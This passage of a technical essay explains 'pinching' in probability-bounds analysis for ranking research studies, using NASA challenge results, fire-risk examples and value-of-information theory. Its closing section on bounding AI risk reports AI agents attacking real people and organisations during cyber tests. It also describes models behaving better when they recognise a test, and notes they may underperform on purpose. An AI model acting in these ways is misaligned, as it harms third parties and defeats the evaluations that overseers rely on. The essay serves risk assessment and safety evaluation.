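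Discarding simulations also inflates the scores. Lye and colleagues built their p-boxes by drawing limits around the results from about 500 sampled sets of parameter values, and a tenth of a constant's range contains only about 50 of them. A smaller sample usually has a narrower range, even if the constant has no effect. For a normally distributed quantity, the range of 50 random draws is on average about 26% narrower than the range of 500. The lowest-ranked constant, e4, scored 23% with one calibration and 26% with the other, so its score could come entirely from the smaller sample. Comparing each score with the reduction from keeping a random tenth of the simulations would have shown how much of the score was due to the constant.

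### Asking about the lowest-ranked constant

In both calibrations, e2 ranked first and e4 last. Lye and colleagues nevertheless made their first request about e4. They reasoned that because e4 had so little influence on the output, the recordings contained almost no information about it, and only the organizers could supply any. After the organizers raised the lower limit for e4, Lye and colleagues ranked the constants again and asked for a higher limit at the lower end of e3, which was in the bottom two in both calibrations.

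Their argument explains why calibration couldn't determine e4, but it doesn't show that e4 was worth knowing. If a constant barely affects the output, learning its value should barely narrow the output. A better reason for the request is that several combinations of constants may fit the recordings equally well, so ruling out some values of e4 could rule out values of the others. When Lye and colleagues recalibrated the staircase version with the new limits, the range for e2 fell by about half, from [0.56, 1.00] to [0.76, 0.97], although they had received no direct information about e2.

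The narrower range was almost certainly wrong. The team later designed an improved controller, received 100 recordings of the full system using it, and calibrated again, which put e2 in [0.78, 0.93]. The team used its last two requests on e4, again, and on the upper limit of e2. The organizers' new range for e2 lay entirely outside the calibrated one, and the next calibration put e2 in [0.54, 0.57]. The range for e1 also moved, from [0.60, 0.73] to [0.44, 0.58].

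The request about e2 was therefore very useful, but mostly because it exposed an error. A pinching score can't predict this kind of benefit because it measures how much a bound would narrow if the truth lay inside the stated limits. Every target that Lye and colleagues had tried for e2 in the previous ranking was at least 0.76.

### Testing each half of the range

In *From inference to design*, Gray, Wimbush and colleagues (2022) used beta distributions and let the varying quantities depend on one another. This added 20 unknown parameters to the original four. They cut each constant's range in half and computed the reduction for each half, rather than looking for the best tenth of the range. This matched the requests more closely, since each request could move only one limit. They measured the total area of p-boxes for 60 quantities that summarize the frequencies in the response.

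Some scores were negative at first because new samples from the narrower range sometimes gave results outside the original bounds, which made the uncertainty seem to grow. Gray and colleagues solved this by reusing stored samples, although they note that very narrow ranges may then contain too few samples to be useful.

They also gave each constant a uniform distribution and ranked the constants by Sobol' indices. The table shows both of their rankings beside those from adaptive pinching. The percentages for Gray and colleagues are averages over the two halves, and the Sobol' indices are total indices after calibration.

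| Analysis | e1 | e2 | e3 | e4 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lye and colleagues, beta distributions | 29% | 33% | 30% | 23% | e2, e3, e1, e4 |
| Lye and colleagues, staircase distributions | 27% | 45% | 32% | 26% | e2, e3, e1, e4 |
| Gray and colleagues, pinching | 14% | 28% | 17% | 5% | e2, e3, e1, e4 |
| Gray and colleagues, Sobol' indices | 0.018 | 0.171 | 0.013 | 0.0002 | e2, e1, e3, e4 |

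All four analyses ranked e2 first and e4 last, which is encouraging, especially since pinching and Sobol' indices measure different things. But the analyses used the same model and recordings, and both teams included researchers from the same institute at the University of Liverpool. The table also omits other entrants, including Pedroni (2021), in *Computational Methods for the Robust Optimization of the Design*, and Bi (2022).

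The order of e1 and e3 depends on which limit of e3 the team expects to change, as well as on the method. For e3, the score for reducing the upper limit was almost five times the score for raising the lower limit. A team would have ranked e3 almost level with e2 if it expected a new upper limit, but well below e1 if it expected a new lower limit. NASA had given the same warning about left and right halves in the earlier challenge.

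The two methods also differed slightly on which limit of e2 to request. Pinching supported a request to reduce the upper limit, and the variance-based analysis supported one to raise the lower limit. Gray and colleagues made one request at this stage and saved three for later. When they ranked the constants again using the new recordings and the full system, e1 moved to first place and e2 fell to third. If they had made all four requests at the start, they would have based them all on the earlier ranking.

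### Predicted and realized narrowing

Neither team reported the area or volume of its output p-boxes after refinement, so nobody can directly compare the actual reductions with the predicted ones. Gray and colleagues describe the improvement as obvious from their plots. Both teams did report ranges for the full system's failure probability under NASA's original design and under their own improved designs.

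| Team and design | After the early requests | After all requests and new recordings | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lye and colleagues, original design | [0.027, 0.275] | [0.039, 0.070] | 87% |
| Lye and colleagues, improved design | [0.015, 0.138] | [0.004, 0.015] | 91% |
| Gray and colleagues, original design | [0, 0.99] | [0, 0.70] | 29% |
| Gray and colleagues, improved design | [0, 0.98] | [0, 0.12] | 88% |

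For their improved design, Lye and colleagues calculated that pinching e2 could narrow the range of failure probabilities by about 55%, to [0.018, 0.080]. The range actually narrowed much more than that, but the final range lies entirely below the predicted one and almost entirely below the original one. If the original bound had been sound, a refinement could only have moved its limits inward. The prediction failed because the calibration had excluded the values of e2 that the organizers' new limits allowed.

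The 91% also includes the effects of changes other than the requested information. Between the two calculations, the team received 100 new recordings, added correlations between three of the five varying quantities, and replaced the p-boxes for all five with single distributions, using the most probable parameter values. The last step removed ignorance by assumption, so some of the narrowing would have occurred even if the organizers had sent nothing.

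Calibration made a larger difference than any request. For NASA's original design, the final range from Gray and colleagues is more than 20 times as wide as the one from Lye and colleagues, although both teams used all four requests. Gray and colleagues kept their distribution parameters uncertain and took the lowest and highest failure probabilities from 10,000 sampled sets of parameter values. Lye and colleagues used narrower intervals and eventually single distributions. The wider range is less useful for a decision, but what happened with e2 makes it hard to argue that the narrower one is more trustworthy.

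Refining the four constants may also have been a poor way to get large reductions in the failure range. Gray and colleagues found that parameters describing the distributions of two varying quantities contributed most to high failure probabilities, and that none of the four constants had much influence. The organizers offered no refinements for those distributions. A ranking of the available studies can therefore be correct even if it omits the largest source of uncertainty.

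A fair test would keep the calibration fixed, apply each of the eight possible changes to a limit separately, and compare the eight reductions with the predictions. Lye and colleagues began with the constant at the bottom of their ranking, and Gray and colleagues ranked the same constant at the top, but their starting models were too different for a comparison to show which strategy was better. The organizers could judge the entries better, and Crespo and Kenny (2022) published their own evaluation in *Synthetic Validation of Responses to the NASA Langley Challenge*.

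Even a clear result would come from one artificial system with four candidate constants. Every request in the challenge cost the same and got an answer, and the teams could assume that the new limits were correct. Researchers choosing between real studies have to allow for different costs and the chance that a study fails or gives a misleading result.

### The 2025 challenge

NASA ran a third challenge with DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses industrial risks. Agrell, Crespo and colleagues (2025) set the problem in *The NASA and DNV Challenge on Optimization Under Uncertainty*, and NASA and DNV accepted responses from January to March 2025. The problem has two varying quantities with unspecified distributions, three unknown constants and three settings that the user controls. NASA's announcement (2024) listed three aims: modeling and refining uncertainty from sparse data, carrying it through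 a model, and optimizing a design. Ranking the unknowns wasn't among them, so the new challenge wasn't designed to repeat the earlier test.

The published entries describe other methods. *Sampling-Based Possibility Theory for Engineering Analysis Under Uncertainty* (Könecke, Schneider and Hanss, 2025) uses possibility theory, an alternative to probability for describing incomplete knowledge. *Taking on the NASA and DNV Challenge 2025* (Manque, Fritsch and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian calibration. *Tackling the NASA and DNV 2025 UQ challenge* (Chopard, Åstrand and Dimitrov, 2025) combines an approximate form of Bayesian calibration with surrogates. None of these three teams presented its entry as a pinching study, though any of them could have pinched a parameter. *An Integrated Uncertainty Quantification and Optimization for solving the 2025 NASA-DNV Challenge* (Rocchetta, Nespoli and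 colleagues, 2025) is the entry most likely to include pinching, because Rocchetta and de Angelis had worked on the halving method with Gray, and Patelli had worked on adaptive pinching with Lye.

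## From a ranking to a research plan

A pinching score doesn't account for what a study would cost, how precise the study's answer could realistically be, or whether the narrower bound would change anyone's decision. A plant owner with a limited budget has to work out all three.

### When the larger narrowing changes nothing

In the first fire example, a fire starts with a probability in [0.1, 0.3] and the door fails with a probability in [0.2, 0.4], so the risk of an uncontained fire lies in [0.02, 0.12]. Suppose the regulator's tolerance limit is 0.10, which falls inside that range. The owner can pay for one of two studies. One would search an insurer's files, which may list fires missing from the plant's records. Finding such fires could raise the lower limit for the fire probability but not reduce the upper one. The other would spot-check the door and might show that it fails less often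 than people feared.

| Study | Input afterwards | Uncontained fire | Reduction | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | [0.02, 0.12] | – | Not shown |
| Insurer's files | Fire starts: [0.25, 0.3] | [0.05, 0.12] | 30% | Not shown |
| Door checks | Door fails: [0.2, 0.32] | [0.02, 0.096] | 24% | Yes |

The files narrow the bound more than the door checks do, but they couldn't settle the case. Even if they showed that the fire probability is exactly 0.3, the risk would lie in [0.06, 0.12]. The door checks would be enough to clear the building if they showed that the door fails in at most a third of fires. But they couldn't justify condemning it, because the risk could be as low as 0.04 even if the door fails in 40% of fires.

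Before ranking studies, it helps to ask which of their possible results would put the whole bound on one side of the limit. A study with no such result can't show by itself whether the risk exceeds the limit, however high its score.

### Achievable narrowing and cost

With sprinklers added, the baseline bound was [0.002, 0.060]. Pinching each input to its midpoint gave scores of 48% for the sprinklers, 38% for the fire probability and 28% for the door. These scores apply only if a study would determine the input exactly. For a real study, the analyst should pinch partially, to an interval as wide as the one the study would probably leave.

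A standard formula gives a rough estimate of that width. If researchers estimate a probability p from n independent trials, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 3.9 × √(p(1 − p)/n) wide. About 80 sprinkler trials would give an interval 0.2 wide around 0.7, and about 320 door checks would give one 0.1 wide around 0.3. For the fire probability, an interval 0.1 wide around 0.2 would require about 250 plant-years of records, such as ten years of records from 25 similar plants. Halving any of these widths requires four times as much data.

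The costs below are invented. The "range" column shows the scores if the narrower interval falls at either end of the original interval instead of in the middle.

| Study | Cost | Input afterwards | Upper limit of risk | Reduction | Range | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler trials | $40,000 | [0.6, 0.8] | 0.048 | 24% | 7–41% | 0.6 |
| Fire records | $10,000 | [0.15, 0.25] | 0.050 | 19% | 3–34% | 1.9 |
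| Door checks | $5,000 | [0.25, 0.35] | 0.0525 | 14% | 2–26% | 2.8 |

Dividing by cost reverses the order. The ranges overlap a great deal, so the new order depends on the results falling near the middle of their ranges. The ratio also overrates very small studies. A $100 phone call that narrowed the bound by 1% would score 10 points per $1,000, even though such a small improvement would hardly matter.

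### Pairs, groups and recomputing

Suppose the tolerance limit for this version is 0.045. None of the three studies alone would bring the upper limit that low with a middling result. The fire records and door checks together would bring it to 0.044, for $15,000. They would also narrow the bound by 31%, more than the sprinkler trials, which cost over twice as much. Ten candidate studies make 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all, so with a slow model the analyst may be able to test only the combinations the budget allows.

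Inputs that the same data would inform should be pinched together from the start. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) estimate how many strokes a city would avoid if transport emissions halved. Four parameters describe how the risk of a stroke rises with pollution. Jackson and colleagues vary all four as a group, because any data on that relationship would probably inform all of them. Pinching one alone would represent a study that informs only that parameter, which probably could not be carried out.

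The analyst should recompute the bound after each study, because the result can change which study is worth doing next. For example, the owner might start with the door checks, which are the cheapest, and then use the new bound to choose the next study.

- If the door's failure probability turns out to lie in [0.2, 0.3], the upper limit of the risk falls to 0.045. This just meets the tolerance limit, and the owner can cancel the records search.
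- If it lies in [0.25, 0.35], the records search is still the right next step.
- If it lies in [0.3, 0.4], the upper limit stays at 0.060, and a middling result from the records would only reduce it to 0.050. Clearing the building would take the records and the sprinkler trials together, at another $50,000. The owner may prefer to buy a better door.

### Value of information

Decision theory puts cost, achievability and relevance into one calculation, the value of information. This is the average improvement in a decision from resolving some uncertainty before making it. The expected value of perfect information about one parameter, usually called the expected value of partial perfect information or EVPPI, is

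EVPPI(φ) = E[maxₐ E(Bₐ | φ)] − maxₐ E(Bₐ)

where φ is the parameter, a is an action, Bₐ is the net benefit of that action and E is an average. In the first term, the decision-maker learns φ and then picks the best action. In the second, the decision-maker has to choose now. *Value of Information* (2017) points out that the EVPPI is an upper bound on the worth of any data that inform only that parameter. To value a specific study, the analyst replaces φ with the data the study might produce, then subtracts its cost. Jackson and colleagues suggest choosing the sample size for which this difference is largest.

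In the example without sprinklers, suppose an uncontained fire would cost $1 million, and the owner could pay $70,000 to move the equipment out and avoid the year's risk. If both probabilities are uniformly distributed over their intervals, staying costs $60,000 on average, so the owner stays. An owner who knew the fire probability would move if it were above 0.233. Averaged over all possible fire probabilities, including those that wouldn't change the decision, this knowledge is worth about $3,300. Knowing the door's failure probability is worth $1,250. Pinching gave the same order, with 60% for the fire probability and 40% for the door's failure probability.

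If moving costs $100,000 instead, both values fall to zero. Staying would cost $90,000 on average even if the fire probability were known to be 0.3, so the owner would stay after learning either probability alone. The pinching scores would still be 60% and 40%. Learning both probabilities could be worthwhile, because staying would cost $120,000 if both were at the top of their ranges.

Unlike pinching, this calculation needs a prior and a utility for each outcome. The prior is a probability distribution describing the decision-maker's beliefs about each uncertain input before the study. The utility here is a price on the fire. People who disagree about the price of a death or a polluted river may still agree on how much a study would narrow a bound.

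When the evidence consists only of limits, the value of information depends heavily on the prior. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proposes calculating the value for every prior that the evidence allows and reporting the lowest and highest. In the $70,000 example, with the door's distribution left uniform, the value of learning the fire probability runs from zero to about $13,300. It is zero for an owner who is already sure of the probability, and highest for one who believes that it is either 0.1 or 0.3 and that 0.3 is twice as likely. The owner therefore can't decide from the limits alone whether to pay $5,000 for the study. *Applying Information Economics and Imprecise Probabilities to Data Collection in Design* also bounds the value of information for engineers who don't know the relevant distributions.

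Iskandar also calculates what information is worth to someone who has no single prior and acts by a fixed rule, such as choosing the action whose worst average outcome is best. An owner who knows only the limits and follows this rule moves the equipment at once, because staying could cost $120,000 on average. Learning the fire probability is then worth nothing, since in the worst case it turns out to be 0.3 and the owner moves anyway. Iskandar shows that in other problems information can be worth more under this rule than under any of the allowed priors.

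### Bounds compared with decision analysis

Decision analysts often screen the inputs with a tornado diagram before they calculate the value of information. They vary each input in turn across its range, hold the others at their best guesses, and draw a bar for the resulting range of outcomes. If no bar crosses the point at which a different action becomes better, they treat the choice as settled.

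Aughenbaugh and Paredis show how this can go wrong. In their example, the advantage of action 1 over action 2 is 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 3, where x₁ lies in [3, 5] with a best guess of 4, and x₂ lies in [2, 7] with a best guess of 5. Varying x₁ alone gives [−12, −8], and varying x₂ alone gives [−16, −1]. Both ranges are negative, so action 2 looks better whatever the true values are. Varying both together with interval arithmetic gives [−18, 1], so action 1 could be better.

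They conclude that probability bounds will always detect when a decision depends on missing knowledge, as long as the stated inputs are correct. The method also raises some false alarms, because the computed bound can be wider than the true one. They argue that for a high-risk system, a false alarm may be better than a missed warning, but in other cases the delay and extra research may cost more than they could save. They note that pinching takes much more computation than a tornado diagram and suggest considering both when setting research priorities.

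Their example also shows the strength of decision analysis when the analyst considers more than one input at a time. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniformly distributed, action 1 is better in less than 1% of cases. Perfect information about both inputs would be worth about 0.003, on a scale where action 2 leads by 8.5 on average. Research is a poor investment here even if the distributions are unknown, because choosing action 2 can lose at most 1, while choosing action 1 can lose up to 18. Pinching x₂ to its best guess would score 79%, but that score doesn't reflect how little is at stake.

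The sea dike makes a much stronger case for bounds. Uniform distributions over the unknowns gave a failure probability of about 0.00001, although the evidence allowed anything up to 0.044. A value-of-information calculation based on those distributions would probably find little reason to study the correction factor M, which had the highest pinching score, yet no measurement supports the distributions. Value of information is the better guide to spending when data justify the priors and people agree on the stakes, as they often do in health economics. Otherwise, an analyst can use pinching to draw up a shortlist of studies and then check whether those studies are worth their cost under several priors.

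### When the truth lies outside the interval

Pinching assumes that a study will find the input somewhere inside its stated limits. Suppose the stated limits on the probability that a fire starts are [0.1, 0.3], but fire records from similar plants show that it is 0.5. The risk then lies in [0.10, 0.20], which is as wide as the baseline bound of [0.02, 0.12], even though the owner now knows one of the two inputs perfectly. A probability above 0.5 would make the new bound wider than the old one. This happens because the baseline was too narrow from the start, with one of its inputs wrong, and not because the study created uncertainty.

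This can happen often. If each limit comes from a 95% confidence interval and the errors are independent, the chance that all the intervals contain the truth is about 86% for three intervals and about 60% for ten. Expert judgment and data from other sites can also be wrong in ways that a confidence interval doesn't cover. In the 2019–20 NASA challenge, one team's calibration excluded the true range of the constant that mattered most.

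An analyst who doubts an interval can widen it and recalculate the scores. Widening the fire probability's interval to [0.05, 0.5] raises the score for pinching it to 0.2 from 60% to 79% and lowers the door's score from 40% to 29%. Weak evidence for an interval is thus another reason to study that input. Like pinching, value of information ignores values outside the interval if the prior gives them no weight, but a decision analyst can choose a prior that gives them some. With either method, it makes sense to keep part of the budget for following up surprises.

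### When learning widens a bound

Even with correct limits, learning something can make a probability less precise. When this happens whatever the observation turns out to be, statisticians call it dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, illustrate it with two flips of a coin. Each flip has a probability of exactly one half of landing heads, but we know nothing about how the flips are linked. They might always match, always differ, or be independent.

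Before the first flip, the probability that the second lands heads is exactly 0.5. The probability that both land heads could be anything from 0 (they always differ) to 0.5 (they always match). If the first flip lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is the probability of both divided by 0.5, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if the first flip lands tails, so we know beforehand that seeing the first result will replace a precise probability for the second with complete ignorance.

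This conflicts with a standard result about a single prior. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) states that the expected value of perfect information can't be negative. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the second flip lands heads. Before the first flip, the average profit is 10 cents. After it, the average profit could be anything from −40 to 60 cents, so a cautious buyer who goes by the worst case would refuse the ticket, and would be better off not seeing the first flip. Iskandar's definition avoids this problem by having the decision-maker commit to a policy before the information arrives. One available policy is to buy the ticket regardless, so seeing the flip can't do any harm.

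In a comment printed with the paper, Constantinos Goutis argues that dilation reveals uncertainty that was already there. We never knew how the flips were linked, but this didn't matter until we tried to use one to predict the other. Dilation also depends on how the analyst updates. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) describes the opposite problem, contraction, in which an interval narrows whatever the observation is. That is suspicious too, because the analyst could have ruled out the same values without looking.

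Wasserman and Seidenfeld found that dilation occurs only when the direction of the dependence is uncertain. If we knew that the flips tended to match, seeing heads on the first would raise the probability of heads on the second. They cited real cases, including an expert system whose designers suggested not collecting the information that caused the dilation. They had no measure of how often dilation affects the events people care about, and advised statisticians neither to worry about it nor to dismiss it.

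Pinching can't show dilation, because a pinched result always lies inside a correctly computed baseline. This is realistic for most research, since a study that finds the average repair time, or the value of a constant, rules out some of the original possibilities and adds none. Dilation matters when the analyst learns a single outcome of something that varies and wants to know the risk given that outcome.

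Suppose half of a pump's spare parts come from the central store, half of its repairs run long, and nobody knows whether the two are linked. Pinching the source of the part to "central store" and leaving everything else unchanged gives a 50% chance of a long repair. But if a technician learns that the part for today's breakdown is coming from the store, the chance of a long repair could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, given the existing records. Narrowing that range would require records that show both the part's source and the repair time for each breakdown.

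## Putting bounds on AI capability and propensity

Pinching needs a risk formula and bounds on every input. In a risk model for AI, some inputs describe capability, which is what a system can do when it tries or is directed to, for example writing malware for a criminal. Others describe propensity, which is how often a system does a given thing of its own accord in stated conditions, such as attacking a stranger's computer. The remaining inputs describe people, such as how many criminals would use the system.

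### Published risk models

Most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report. Researchers also disagree about the structure of the scenarios and the values of the inputs. Only a few published models have numbers that an analyst could pinch.

The most detailed come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. They designed the method for cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and one of its stated uses is to find where new evaluations would reduce uncertainty most. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine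 types of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of each step of the attack, such as getting into the network, given that the previous step succeeded. The cyber report compares attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers whose AI can solve even the hardest tasks chosen from two benchmarks. AI has improved so much since October 2025 that the last case is probably the most relevant now.

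Nine human experts estimated the inputs for ransomware attacks on small companies, and language models prompted to imitate experts estimated them for the other eight scenarios. Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each estimate and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. For the sensitivity analysis, they used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the distribution of total loss shifts or changes shape when one factor is fixed. All four factors contributed about equally, so the result gives little guidance on what to study.

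Pinching might separate the factors better, because delta also counts shifts that leave the loss just as uncertain. To try it, an analyst could replace the fitted distributions with the experts' lowest and highest plausible values. Raising any factor raises the loss, so the endpoint rule applies. The ransomware model has ten inputs, so computing the baseline bound and one pinched bound per input would take 22 evaluations of the formula. But the baseline bound would be very wide. If ten inputs were each uncertain by a factor of three, their product would be uncertain by a factor of about 59,000. For a range that wide, the logarithmic scores described earlier may be easier to use than dollar widths.

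*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) starts with a systematic search for hazards, then traces how each could lead to harm. Its formula multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse leads to harm. Assessors choose from broad likelihood bands that span powers of ten. Each band is already an interval, so these assessments may be the easiest to pinch. For harm that nobody intended, the AI system's propensity to behave harmfully would have to replace the probability of misuse.

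No published study appears to have used pinching or p-boxes to estimate risks from AI. The closest work uses related mathematics for other purposes. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) lists interval probabilities and evidence theory, the source of Dempster-Shafer structures, as ways to express uncertainty that ordinary frequencies can't capture. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses sets of probability distributions to design rules for AI companies.

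### Limits on capability

Test scores are the most common evidence about capability. In October 2025, the best score on BountyBench, one of the two benchmarks in the cyber models, was 12.5%, equivalent to solving five of its 40 real software vulnerabilities. The 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 27%, but this accounts only for chance in which vulnerabilities the benchmark includes. It is also uncertain how much an AI with a given score would help a real attacker, and for some steps, such as tricking an employee, neither benchmark tests the skill directly.

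An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. The evaluator METR estimates horizons mainly from software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

Errors in capability estimates can be large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved most of the available tasks, so there were few long ones left to show where it would start to fail. Its chance of success on a job that takes a person 20 hours could therefore be well below or well above 50%. Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last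 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of skilled work, which could cost more than a million dollars.

Capability also changes while the analyst is studying it. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, nearly as much as the 12-fold gap between the limits for Opus 4.6. If a risk estimate covers the next year, its upper limit on capability has to allow for models that don't exist yet.

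The way analysts calculate a horizon adds further uncertainty. The usual method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the data for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As with the sea dike's correction factor M, the shape of the curve is in doubt as well as its slope. An analyst can calculate the input with both curves and use the lowest and highest results.

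A system's best performance can also be much better than its reliable performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and with repeated tries they could solve every group at least once. But they scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across tries and variants. The questions were chosen from types that at least one model had gotten wrong, so reliability on ordinary easy tasks may be higher.

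The right performance figure for a risk model depends on how the harm happens. Best performance matters when a criminal can retry an exploit until it works, while reliability matters when an unattended agent must complete many steps without alerting anyone. An analyst who hasn't specified the number of tries might enter the whole range of figures, but part of that range's width comes from the vague definition, and defining the input more precisely would remove that part without any research.

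Failed tests put only a weak upper bound on a model's capability. The model may succeed with better prompts or tools, or it may have underperformed on purpose.

### Limits on propensity

Suppose testers run an AI agent n times and it never does the harmful thing. If its true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

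(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.00. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be anywhere from zero to 1%.

Risk models often require the probability of at least one event over many runs, which can be large even when the rate per run is small. The last column below assumes that people use the agent 1,000 times a year in the same conditions as the test.

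| Clean test runs | Upper limit per run | Upper limit for at least one event in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

We can apply the same rule to history. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that the absence of recent biological weapons attacks sets an upper limit on their frequency. Thirty years without an attack would give a limit of about 10% a year, but only if future years resemble past ones, and new AI capabilities are a reason to doubt that.

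When events do occur, the interval has a lower limit above zero. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, discovered that AI agents had attacked real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. The 95% interval for Mythos 5's rate is about 10% to 36%. For the other models together, which had one event in 79 runs, it is about 0.03% to 7%. Pooling all the runs gives a rate of 8%, which is outside both intervals and so describes neither group.

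The choice of which runs to count can matter even more. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which the model might have had internet access and found three of the cases, or one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found all four, or one in 120 million. But the larger set included many non-cyber tasks that gave the model little opportunity to break into anything. An analyst estimating how often a model does something when it has the opportunity should exclude runs without that opportunity.

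As the missed fourth case shows, reviewers don't catch everything. If they notice only half of all events, the upper limit after n clean runs is about 6/n instead of 3/n. Repeating similar runs also adds less information than it seems to. If testers run ten scenarios 100 times each and the results within each scenario are nearly identical, the evidence is closer to ten runs than to 1,000. The upper limit after ten clean runs is about 26%.

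### When tests differ from deployment

UK AISI ran its cyber tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. An interval of 10% to 36% therefore applies only to that challenge under those conditions. The rate could be far lower for ordinary customers, and it might be higher in other uses, such as when an agent works unsupervised for weeks.

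Models that recognize tests make the problem harder. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the cyber evaluation in simulations. Mythos 5 often asserted in its written reasoning, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results for models from other companies.

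UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that the situation was a test. Their lower attack rate could come from a real improvement, from behaving better only when they recognize a test, or from some of both.

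A model that behaves well when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is, while one that attacks because it treats the targets as simulated may look more dangerous than it would be in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An analyst who follows this advice wouldn't lower the limit to zero just because the model described the attack as part of a test.

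A cautious analyst can discard clean runs in which the model recognized the test. If the model's reasoning mentions a test in 240 of 300 clean runs, 60 remain, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 5%. Even 5% may be too low, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

The difference between tests and deployment can also be an input of its own:

rate in deployment = rate in tests × transfer factor

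If the transfer factor lies between 0.01 and 2 (invented limits) and the test rate between 10% and 36%, the rate in deployment would lie between 0.1% and 72%. More runs of the same test would narrow only the test rate. Keeping the factor separate lets the analyst pinch it and see how much a study of real deployments could narrow the deployment range.

### Expert estimates

Analysts ask experts to estimate inputs that no test can measure, such as how many criminal groups will adopt an AI tool or how much a victim will lose. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Each expert made about 50 estimates per round.

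The experts differed in how well their stated uncertainty matched their disagreement with the group. We might expect an expert to give a wider interval when their best guess is further from the group average. The correlation between interval width and this distance ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. The experts' estimates also varied much more for quantities such as the number of attackers than for probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

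One way to combine the nine experts' intervals is to give each a mass of one-ninth, which produces a Dempster-Shafer structure. But this treats disagreement as real variation, which is hard to justify for a single unknown number, such as how many ransomware groups are active this year. The cautious alternative is a single interval from the lowest limit any expert gives to the highest. One careless answer can then set a limit, so the analyst should check the reasons behind extreme values. In the ransomware study, one expert's estimate for attackers with AI was three times lower than the figure for attackers without it, which the expert had apparently overlooked.

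Iskandar describes how a median or other summary figure tightens a p-box built from limits alone. If an expert can defend a median as well as a minimum and maximum, the breadth of the p-box falls by exactly half, wherever the median lies. But the median has to describe something the expert knows about how the quantity varies, not a best guess about a fixed number.

Overconfidence is a greater danger than wide disagreement, because an interval that is too narrow lowers the input's pinching score and steers research away from it. This could happen with the language models' estimates in the cyber report, which implied that AI would reduce the expected losses from ransomware attacks on large companies and from state espionage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' intervals, which were often much narrower and more symmetric than the baseline intervals and so left out the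 very large losses. For the ransomware scenario that both the models and human experts assessed, the experts predicted much larger increases in risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

### A 95% interval is not a sure bound

Pinching treats each input's limits as certain, but if those limits come from ten independent 95% confidence intervals, the chance that all ten contain their true values is about 60%, as calculated earlier.

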